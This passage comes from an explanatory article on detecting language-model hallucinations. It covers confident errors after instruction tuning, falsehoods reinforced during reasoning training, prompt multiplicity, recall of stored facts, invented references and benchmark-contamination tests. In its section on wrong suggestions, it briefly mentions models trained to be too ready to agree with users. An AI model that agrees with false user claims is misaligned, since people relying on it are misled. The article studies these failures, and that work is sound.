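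Giving the model the definitions raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%, so it could apply them well enough. Asking it to first explain the terms from its own knowledge raised accuracy only to 71%. Many of the stable errors therefore seem to combine a remembered meaning with otherwise sound reasoning. A tester who looks only at the entropy could not distinguish them from a memorised falsehood.

A second model may make the same mistake as the first. Of the questions GPT-6 Astra got wrong, DeepSeek V4 Flash also got 78% wrong. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the figure would be about 29%. These results come from questions with four fixed options, which measure the spread of answers more coarsely than open-ended questions do. A model also drafted the answer key. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 of the invented-vocabulary questions, and both supported the key on 18.

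### Confident errors after instruction tuning

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this further training makes models much more confident in their errors. The study compared five open base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA.

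The researchers called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Each base model gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers. The instruction-tuned versions each gave between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. One gave Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*, and another gave Saskatoon, rather than Regina, as the capital of Saskatchewan.

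Huang and colleagues also followed one version of Llama 3.1 through its published stages of training. The base model made 63 confident errors. The number rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences, and 852 after reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check. They blame the preference training in particular. Its objective always rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, however wide the gap already is. They argue that when the model doesn't know the fact, it widens the gap by becoming more certain without becoming more accurate.

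The researchers drew ten more answers to each question at temperature 0.7 to see whether the confident errors were stable. They report that 68.4% of the confident errors in instruction-tuned models came back unchanged, and that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51, close to guessing, on instruction-tuned ones.

The fall in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.51 doesn't establish that semantic entropy is useless on all modern assistants, because Huang and colleagues don't say which questions the two figures cover. Their appendix reports similar results for a related measure, agreement across ten samples, which scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. Those scores cover only answers with a token probability of at least 0.95, 500 right and 500 wrong for each model. Selecting such confident answers removes most of the variation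 that repeated sampling could detect, so a score near 0.5 is expected. If the 0.51 comes from a similar selection, it doesn't apply to questions in general.

Confident errors were also a minority, making up about 5% to 16% of the instruction-tuned models' errors by the paper's counts. The average AUROC of 0.790 in the *Nature* study came entirely from chat and instruction-tuned models, and Ciosek and colleagues likewise got AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.88 on such models with five samples per question. Instruction tuning alone therefore doesn't reduce semantic entropy's performance to chance, although it may well create a group of errors on which the measure fails.

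The share of repeated errors depends heavily on temperature. Huang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 of the confident errors from two instruction-tuned models:

| Temperature | Errors repeated, Mistral-7B | Errors repeated, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% |

At temperature 1, which the *Nature* study used, fewer than half of the errors persisted. But the correct answer still appeared in only about one sample in nine, so most of the new answers were wrong too. Agreement across samples remained a poor detector, with AUROCs of 0.548 and 0.525, probably because the correct answers also became less stable.

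An entropy figure is hard to interpret without the settings used to measure it. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that chose option D on a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits (1.33 nats). The example is meant to show that sampling can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show up in token probabilities. But with a token entropy that low, five samples at temperature 1 would almost always all be D, so the two measurements presumably used different settings.

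The exact numbers in *The Alignment Paradox* also need some caution, because its tables are inconsistent. In one, the base version of Huang and colleagues' Mistral-7B is more accurate than the instruction-tuned version, and in another it is less accurate on both sets of questions. The increase in confident errors appears in both tables, so that finding looks more reliable than the accuracy figures.

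The wrong answers suggest that a model can repeat an error without having memorised a false statement. The researchers sorted the errors in a sample of 500 that they had checked by hand. In 44% of cases, the model had named a close neighbour of the right answer, such as Ian Fleming as the author of a John le Carré spy novel. In another 32%, it had chosen a more famous or typical example, such as Saskatoon. The model may name Fleming each time because it associates him strongly with spy novels, even if no text it was trained on credits him with the book.

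### How a model can memorise its own falsehoods

A model may also store falsehoods that it made up during its own training. Many developers train models to write out their reasoning and then reward them if the final answer is correct. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) point out in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that the reward applies to the whole text, including any false statements in the reasoning. In their illustration, a model suggests that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes it back, and then gives a correct final answer. The reward still makes the model more likely to repeat the claim about Arizona.

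The researchers trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two sets of questions. One set was about stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension collection whose text they first had to teach the models, and the other was general trivia. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to find false statements in reasoning that had led to a correct, rewarded answer. GPT-4.1-mini also turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question whose options were that statement and three plausible alternatives.

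To see whether training made the model more likely to choose the falsehood, they defined a memorisation score. If the model produced the falsehood $h$ at step $p$, and training ended at step $T$, the score is

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \;-\; a(M_p, h).$$

$M_j$ is the model at step $j$, and $a$ is 1 if that model chooses the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers saved the model at eight evenly spaced points instead of testing it after every step. If a model rejected the falsehood before the update but chose it at four of the five points that followed, the score would be 0.8.

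The score averaged 4.83 percentage points for falsehoods that the training had rewarded and 0.17 for falsehoods from questions that the models never trained on. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model more certain of everything, but the small score for the untrained falsehoods suggests that this general certainty explains little of the increase.

Retracting a statement made almost no difference. On the trivia questions, the scores for retracted falsehoods were within 0.18 points of the scores for the others. The models also rejected the falsehoods less often after the update, choosing "None of the above" 7.23 percentage points less often when it replaced one of the alternatives. They retained the falsehoods after a second round of training.

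An increase of 4.83 points is modest, and choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it without help. Atmakuru and Goyal say that their scores are not the probability of a hallucination in free writing. As a closer check, they measured how likely the model was to write each falsehood in reply to the original question. After the update, this probability rose sharply for rewarded falsehoods, with no comparable rise for the others. Neither measure shows how often a model would bring up the falsehood by itself, or whether it would repeat the falsehood in all ten samples.

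If the effect carries over to ordinary answers, it would turn confabulations into memorised answers. Each falsehood would begin as an arbitrary invention in one sample, and repeating the question at that stage would probably expose it. After enough training, the model might give the same false answer consistently, even though nobody had written it on a web page.

### What a wide or narrow spread means

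A wide spread shows that the model's answer depends partly on chance, which is a good reason not to rely on any single sample. It doesn't prove that the model is making things up, because the question may be ambiguous. If the tester asks who played their first gig at the Boardwalk without naming the city, five replies might name Oasis and five the Clash. The entropy is 0.69 nats, but each band is right for one of two clubs with that name. Adding "in Manchester" should remove most of the spread if ambiguity caused it, but not if the model is guessing. A request with many correct answers, such as "Name a band from Manchester", also produces a wide spread.

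Unreliable reasoning can look like guessing too. Suppose a model calculates the answer to the pencil problem ten times and gets 369 seven times, and 379, 359 and 408 once each. The entropy is 0.94 nats, slightly more than for the ten replies about the Boardwalk, although the model worked out every answer from the numbers in the question. The entropy measures how much the answers vary but not why, so the tester should also look at the wrong answers.

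If the answers vary little, the model is unlikely to be choosing at random among several answers, at least for that prompt and temperature. The answer can still be false, and it may change when the question is reworded, even if the model answers each version consistently. Researchers call this prompt multiplicity.

A narrow spread of answers does not show where they came from. Ten replies of "Oasis", ten of "369" and ten of "Saskatoon" all have an entropy of 0, but the first may be memorised, the second may be calculated, and the third is a consistent error.

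## What does asking about the same fact in different ways show?

Suppose a model names Oasis in all ten replies to one wording of the Boardwalk question, and the Stone Roses in all ten replies to another. The semantic entropy is 0 for each wording, so a tester who tried only one would think the answer was stable. Across all twenty replies, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers. Asking in different ways can therefore expose variation that repeating one wording misses. It can also show that a model has stored a fact even though it gets one question about it wrong.

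### Four ways to ask again

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester? |
| Paraphrase | What well-known group made its live debut at Manchester's Boardwalk? |
| Reverse question | Where did Oasis play their first gig? |
| Indirect question | Who was in the line-up when that band first played there? |
| Suggested wrong answer | The Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk in Manchester, didn't they? |

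A paraphrase should have the same answer as the original, so a different answer means the model is sensitive to the wording. A reverse question swaps what the tester gives with what they ask for. An indirect question asks for details that go with the fact. A model that has invented the fact will usually have to invent the details too, and may invent different ones each time.

Reverse questions are easy to write badly. Many bands may have played their first gig at the Boardwalk, so the original question has to ask for a "famous" band. The reverse question doesn't need that word, because Oasis had only one first gig. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many right answers, so the question also has to name the director.

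If a model accepts a wrong suggestion, it may be unsure of the answer, or its training may have made it too ready to agree with users. A tester can find out which by suggesting several wrong bands in separate conversations. A model that accepts all of them is probably just agreeing, while one that accepts only the Stone Roses may associate that band with the club. A model that rejects them all has a firm answer, but that answer could still be a falsehood it has learned. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) instead adds an expression of certainty or doubt to the question, without suggesting an answer, and checks whether the model's answer stays the same.

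### How often answers change with the prompt

A model's accuracy can stay almost the same across versions of a test while many of its individual answers change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this *prompt multiplicity*. They measured it in 16 open models from six families, with up to 30 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They asked each question in 10 to 50 versions and took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. This involves no random sampling, so every change in the answer came from the prompt.

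They use two measures. *Ambiguity* is the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers. If $G(p_i(x_k))$ is the model's answer to question $x_k$ in version $p_i$, the ambiguity over $n$ questions is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{i,j}\; \mathbb{1}\left[G(p_i(x_k)) \neq G(p_j(x_k))\right].$$

*Self-consistency* applies to a single question. It is the probability that two randomly chosen versions lead to the same answer:

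$$SC_k = \Pr_{i,j}\left[G(p_i(x_k)) = G(p_j(x_k))\right].$$

For example, if the model answers Oasis to 18 of 20 versions of a question and the Stone Roses to the other two, the self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The researchers treat an answer as consistent at 0.8 or above, so this one just passes. But the question still counts towards ambiguity, because one version with a different answer is enough. Ambiguity therefore tends to rise with the number of versions.

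The table gives the range across the 16 models on the three benchmarks that the researchers discuss most.

| Benchmark | What changed between versions | Versions | Average accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Order of six example questions and answers | 50 | 20–39% | 14–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR (continuations of Wikipedia text) | Wording, changed by a paraphrasing model | 10 | 30–53% | 37–48% |
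| Med-HALT (medical questions) | Order of the answer options | 20 | 28–40% | 31–70% |

On Med-HALT, ten of the 16 models changed their answers to more than half of the questions, yet the standard deviation of their accuracy across versions of the prompt was at most 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy can stay level because gains and losses cancel out. If a model gets 35 of 100 questions right, and a new version of the prompt makes it get 12 of those wrong and 12 others right, it still scores 35%, although at least 24 answers have changed.

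Two models with the same accuracy can also differ in consistency. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both scored about 35% on Med-HALT, but ambiguity was 61% for the first and 31% for the second. Ganesh and colleagues sort answers into those that are consistently right, those that are consistently wrong, and those that depend on the prompt. They call the last group randomness, even when the answer to the standard prompt is correct. The models were consistently right less often than their accuracy suggests.

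On TruthfulQA, most errors were consistent. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. On Med-HALT, a much larger share of the answers changed with the prompt. Asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, the same model chose 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the order of the options. Some Med-HALT questions refer to images that the models never received, so they could sometimes only guess.

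The contrast between TruthfulQA and Med-HALT fits the idea that models learn popular myths firmly and guess at obscure medical facts. But the researchers also varied the prompts differently, leaving the TruthfulQA questions themselves unchanged and shuffling the answer options on Med-HALT. They read the model's Med-HALT answer from the label it chose, so a model that tends to choose option A would change its answer with almost every shuffle. Of the three benchmarks in the table, only Wiki-FACTOR tests paraphrases, and the researchers didn't check that its automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning.

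The scoring method may also exaggerate the changes. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They found that modern models were less sensitive to the template than earlier work had suggested. They attribute much of the reported sensitivity to rigid answer matching and to scoring options by their probability, which is the method Ganesh and colleagues used.

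Calderon and colleagues did not find an effect of wording in 104 tests, which supports the same conclusion but doesn't rule out prompt multiplicity. Their tests compared overall success rates, which can stay the same when some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. A tester who wants to know whether a particular answer depends on wording still has to reword that question.

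If the model can search for information, a change of wording may affect the search instead of the model's memory. Ganesh and colleagues gave their models Wikipedia passages found by a simple word-based search. Consistently correct answers became more common, but many consistent errors turned into answers that varied with the wording. Without the passages, one model almost always said that a bar owner retired in 1992. Only some paraphrases retrieved the document with the correct year, 1989, and the model gave that year only for those. Its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45, although the model had not changed.

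### Do detectors find errors or inconsistency?

Ganesh and colleagues also conclude that hallucination detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. They tested four detectors on the three benchmarks in the table. For each model, they compared the average detector scores of right and wrong answers, then those of consistent and inconsistent answers. They used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the differences tended in one direction across the 16 models.

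Eleven of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark showed a significant difference (p < 0.05) for consistency, and six did for correctness. The detectors were therefore related more reliably to consistency than to correctness, but saying "not correctness" overstates the difference. A p-value doesn't measure how well a detector separates individual answers. The researchers also acknowledge that averaging the scores may hide some of the detectors' predictive power.

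The experiment also did not test the methods that rely on repeated sampling. Its version of entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the given options. Its version of SelfCheckGPT uses the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the chosen answer is correct. Semantic entropy, which uses repeated samples, detected errors much better than chance in the *Nature* study, so it carries some information about correctness.

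How well inconsistency between answers predicts errors depends on the kind of errors a model makes. If a detector recognises inconsistent answers perfectly and a model's correct answers are all consistent, the detector's AUROC for errors depends on the share of wrong answers that are inconsistent. It is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 when that share is 80%, and 0.6 when it is 20%. On TruthfulQA, where most errors were consistent, none of the four detectors had a significant relation to correctness.

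Two other papers stress the limits of consistency. *Position*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most uncertainty measures only group a model's answers by similarity, so they miss errors that the model repeats consistently. *The DECK Taxonomy* divides hallucinations into four types according to whether the sampled answers agree and whether the model gives its tokens a high probability. Each type needs a different combination of detectors.

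### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A model that answers one question about a fact correctly and another wrongly may have trouble retrieving the fact. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to separate this problem from missing knowledge. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The ten questions have three purposes:

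- **Storage.** Two questions come with the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name would appear. One leaves the model to continue the sentence, and the other asks for the bassist's name.
- **Recall.** Four questions come without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each in wording close to the article and in more natural wording.
- **Recognition.** Four multiple-choice questions repeat the recall questions with the right answer among the options.

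A direct question asks for the name that comes later in the source text, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes earlier. If an article says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, then "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" is the reverse question, even if a tester asks it first.

The researchers tested 13 models from the GPT, Gemini and Gemma families, with and without thinking. They drew eight answers to each question at temperature 1, about 4.5 million in all. Another model graded the answers. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade for the question is

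$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q},$$

and the model passes if the grade is above 0.5. The formula leaves out refusals and answers that are only partly right.

A model has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of the two storage questions with thinking switched off. The researchers switched thinking off so that the model couldn't work out a fact it hadn't stored. One pass is enough because a model that has stored the fact may still fail one of the questions for another reason. For example, it may continue the sentence sensibly without mentioning the bassist.

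A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four recall questions. The definition requires all four because someone who relies on the model needs it to recall the fact however they ask. For example, a model that knows Paterson played bass in Love and Money should also be able to name the band when asked which one Paterson helped to form.

Counting a fact as stored after one correct answer, but as recalled only after four, makes the gap between storage and recall look larger. If a model passed each recall question for 93% of its facts, and its failures on the four questions were independent, it would pass all four for only 75% of them. But the stricter rule doesn't explain the whole gap. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

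Combining the two definitions with the effect of thinking gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 43.5% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 20.3% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 19.0% | 31.6% |
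| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 14.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

Thinking recovered 64% of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 58%.

*Inference without encoding* means that a model fails both storage questions but passes all four recall questions once it can think. Calderon and colleagues use the band Oasis to illustrate how this might happen. A model could reason its way to an answer to what looks like a pure recall question by combining the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there, and that the club hosted early gigs by new bands. These facts make the Boardwalk only a good guess, however. Other facts with this profile may be stored in a way that the two storage questions failed to reveal.

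The word "encoded" also makes storage sound easier to establish than it is, because the text before the missing name, typically about 100 words, may help the model guess it. However, the researchers chose names that should be hard to guess, and their main findings held when they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99. Using Wikipedia also favours the models, because developers are likely to include it in the training text.

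Recall is worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. But without thinking, it recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. The questions a model is most likely to get wrong are therefore often about facts it has encoded.

Reverse questions are also harder for most of the models. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. Earlier researchers called this the reversal curse, and one explanation was that models learn a fact in only one direction. That is less likely given that nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones when the questions were multiple-choice. They seem to have learned the link in both directions but to have trouble producing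 the answer to the reverse question. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap from about 9 percentage points to 2.

With thinking, the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models became more consistent as well as more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight. This suggests better access to the fact, because merely producing more varied answers could raise the chance of a correct one but would not make the models more consistent. Gemma 3 models with at least 4 billion parameters became less consistent when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways in which thinking can aid recall. The extra tokens let the network do more computation, whatever their content, and related facts that the model writes down first can make the answer easier to retrieve.

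These results suggest that a model may have stored a fact even if its answers about it are inconsistent. Suppose a model answers that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, but names the Stone Roses when the tester asks which famous band made its debut there. The answer "the Stone Roses" may well be a guess, but the model has probably stored the correct fact. Supplying the text that leads up to the fact, offering options or allowing more thinking may help the model recall it. A search tool or more training data would supply missing knowledge, but the model may only need help to use what it has.

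A tester who doesn't know the right answer can still ask a reverse question about the model's answer. If the model names the Stone Roses, the tester can start a new conversation and ask where the band played its first gig. A different venue would be a reason to doubt the original answer, but it wouldn't prove that the model had invented it, because models also fail reverse questions about facts they have stored.

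### Asking who wrote an invented paper

Indirect questions proved useful early on for finding invented references. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics. They counted a title as invented if an exact-phrase search on Bing found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with this method on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. Many of the invented titles were combinations of real ones, so a made-up answer could still contain memorised parts.

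The researchers then tried to detect the invented papers using only the model that had produced them. For the direct question, they asked the model whether the paper existed and used the share of "yes" answers in ten samples as the score. For the indirect question, they asked three times, in separate sessions, who had written the paper, and then had the model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped.

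They compare this with the advice that detectives should interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. "What was the suspect holding?" is a better test than "Was the suspect holding a gun?" because two witnesses who are guessing could easily both say yes. Similarly, a model can repeatedly answer yes when asked whether an invented paper exists, but it is less likely to give the same made-up authors three times.

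For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking for authors worked better than asking whether the paper existed. For GPT-4, the two methods worked about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.878 for asking for authors and 0.887 for the best version of the question about existence. Combining them worked best for every model, though neither method was effective on GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama 2 models.

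The indirect question fails when the title suggests an author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. All three times, it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*, so its consistent answer came from a memory of a different book. Conversely, a real work can look invented if the model learned its title but not its authors. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that this may also happen when a model has stored an obscure paper's authors but can't recall them.

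Agrawal and colleagues point out that looking a paper up in a publication index is a more accurate way to find out whether it exists. Indirect questions are more useful for claims that no index covers. Farquhar and colleagues later applied a similar idea to ordinary facts by turning each claim in a biography into several questions.

### Telling ignorance from several right answers

A model may give different answers because it hasn't learned the right one or because the question has several right answers. In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed telling these cases apart by putting the model's earlier answers into the prompt and asking again. They assumed that the earlier answers will influence a model that is guessing but not one that has learned several right answers.

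Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the resulting measure as a comparison of two distributions. One is the distribution of answers that the model gives in sequence, and the other is what it would be if the answers were independent. For two successive answers $a$ and $b$, the measure is their mutual information:

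$$I = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Suppose a model answers "Name a band from Manchester" with Oasis half the time and the Stone Roses half the time, whatever earlier answer the prompt contains. Each of the four possible pairs of answers has a probability of 0.25, and the mutual information is 0. Then suppose the model is guessing between the same two bands on the Boardwalk question, and repeats the earlier answer 90% of the time. The two matching pairs each have a probability of 0.45, the other two each have a probability of 0.05, and the mutual information is 0.37 nats. The semantic entropy of the first answers is 0.69 nats in both cases, so only the mutual information distinguishes them.

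The assumption can easily fail. When the prompt already contains "Oasis", repeating the request might lead a model to name another band. If it always switched, the mutual information would be 0.69 nats, higher than for the guesser, even though both of its answers were right.

Mutual information did poorly in later tests, especially on the ambiguous questions it was supposed to help with. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a small network to predict errors from each of several uncertainty measures. They scored each measure on how well its predictions picked out answers to reject, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. For the model Qwen3-14B, mutual information scored 0.014 and semantic entropy scored 0.421 on AmbigQA, a set of real questions, many of which have more than one reading. On TriviaQA, where most questions have one answer, the scores were 0.204 and 0.641.

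Semantic entropy also works less well when questions have several answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of current uncertainty measures fell close to chance on ambiguous questions. *MAQA* (2024) found a smaller effect on AmbigQA than on questions that ask for several answers, and suggests this is because most AmbigQA questions still call for a single answer.

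*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates these cases with 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one has several valid answers (such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War), and one is too vague to answer without clarification. Across five models and 16 uncertainty measures, having several valid answers raised the uncertainty scores, but vagueness lowered them. A model may therefore keep answering one reading of a vague question instead of spreading its answers over all of them. If it always answers as if "the Boardwalk" means the club in Manchester, ten identical answers won't show that the question was ambiguous.

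Staliūnaitė and colleagues added a separate estimate of whether each question was ambiguous, which raised semantic entropy's score from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to as much as 0.761 on TriviaQA. For the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which has two accepted answers, 256 and 21, the estimate cut the predicted chance of error from 73.8% to almost zero. These scores may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose their settings using the same questions on which they report results. Ambiguity is also hard to predict, with AUROCs of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. The method also needs training questions labelled as ambiguous or clear.

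## How can you tell whether the model has seen the question before?

A model that answers 369 to every rewording of the pencil problem may have memorised the answer from its training text. Few developers publish that text, so a tester usually has to look for evidence in the model's behaviour. Researchers use the term "contamination" when training text contains test questions, whether exact or reworded, and they have developed several tests for it.

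| Test | What the tester does | What the test assumes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated question | Gives the model the start of a question and compares its continuation with the real ending | The ending is too unpredictable to guess | Outputs only |
| Hidden option | Hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it | A model that hasn't seen the question can't guess the option | Outputs only |
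| Dataset order | Compares the probability of a dataset in its published order with its probability in shuffled orders | A model that hasn't seen the dataset has no preference for the published order | Probabilities for text that the tester supplies |
| Peakedness | Draws many samples and counts how many have almost the same wording | Only memorised text keeps coming back in nearly the same words | Outputs only |
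| Damaged input (PEARL) | Adds small errors to a text and looks for a sudden drop in performance | Recall depends on a close match with the training text | Outputs, plus text the model can't have seen |

These tests mostly check whether the model has memorised a text's wording. A positive result is evidence that the text was in the model's training data, but the model may still work out its answer to a question in that text.

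### Completing a truncated question

Suppose a tester gives a model only the words "A shop has 17 boxes", and the model continues "of 24 pencils and gives away 39 pencils", exactly as in the original problem. Nothing in the opening determines the other two numbers. A model that picked two-digit numbers at random would get both right about once in 8,100 tries, so the match is strong evidence that the model has seen the problem. If the tester removes only the final words, "are left", an exact match shows very little, because almost any model could supply them.

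Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this test on several sets of mathematics problems. They gave the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem as plain text and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. They counted how often it reproduced the rest of the problem exactly. The table shows the results at 60% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, and Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size.

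| Problems | Number | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |

The newer problems make the result for MATH-500 convincing. If Qwen could complete problems just because it was good at mathematics, it should also have completed some from LiveMathBench. The two AIME sets come from the same American competition in successive years, and Qwen completed six problems from 2024 but none from 2025.

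The test becomes less reliable when the missing part is short. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen completed five of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen's release, and Llama completed three. They presumably guessed predictable endings. A set of questions can also be public for years without the test detecting any trace of it in a model. Researchers had been using MinervaMath since 2022, but Qwen completed only one of its 272 problems.

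Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer to the original problem. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen produced the correct answer for 53.6% of MATH-500 and 2.0% of LiveMathBench, compared with 2.4% and 1.0% for Llama. Qwen may have memorised the MATH-500 questions but not their answers, and solved the problems after restoring the text. One problem asks for how many integers *n* greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. Given the first 40% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B restored the rest, wrote out a solution and correctly answered 7. Once it had restored the question, it could have counted the divisors of 24 that are greater than 1. Correct answers would be better evidence of recall if the model gave them without restoring the missing details, because it would then lack the information needed to calculate them.

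Wu and colleagues also have some indirect evidence that Qwen recalled answers. Earlier studies had found that further training improved Qwen's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. When Wu and colleagues repeated this with newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement but random rewards did not. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve stored answers to MATH-500. This is plausible, but the new problems were long arithmetic expressions, which differ from the competition problems in MATH-500 in more ways than being new.

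The truncation test also depends on the wording. A model may have trained on a reworded copy of a question, perhaps from a web forum or from text that another model generated. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated this in reverse by giving paraphrased questions, with the same numbers, to models whose developers had reported training on the originals. Qwen2.5-Math received 40% of each question and produced 16 continuations, which counted as a success if any contained the right answer. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the success rate fell from 0.398 for the original wording to 0.176 for the paraphrases. On MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes, it fell from 0.386 to 0.191.

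With 16 tries per question, the remaining successes could easily include lucky guesses, so they don't prove that the model recognised the paraphrased questions. But the fall of more than half shows how much the test relies on matching words. Lan and colleagues propose a different test, the Zero-CoT Probe, which removes the written reasoning instead of part of the question.

### Guessing a hidden answer option

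For multiple-choice questions, a tester can hide one of the wrong options, tell the model which option is correct, and ask for the original text of the hidden one. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 as *Testset Slot Guessing*. The test hides a wrong option because knowing the subject should not be enough to work out exactly which wrong options the examiner chose.

Many wrong options are easy to guess. If the visible options for the pencil problem are 359, 369 and 379, a model may well guess 349 or 389 without having seen the question. If the visible options for the Boardwalk question are Oasis, the Stone Roses and Happy Mondays, the hidden one is probably another Manchester band. A correct guess is much stronger evidence that the model has seen the question when the hidden option is long or oddly worded.

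Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In one task, they hid an answer option and counted how often the model reproduced it exactly or partially, where a partial match meant that at least half of the tokens overlapped. In another, they removed one long word from the question and asked the model to restore it.

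| Model | Hidden option, exact | Hidden option, partial | Missing word, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 37.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.0% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9% | 43.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 37.0% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 42.7% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Average | 14.2% | 45.8% | 47.4% |

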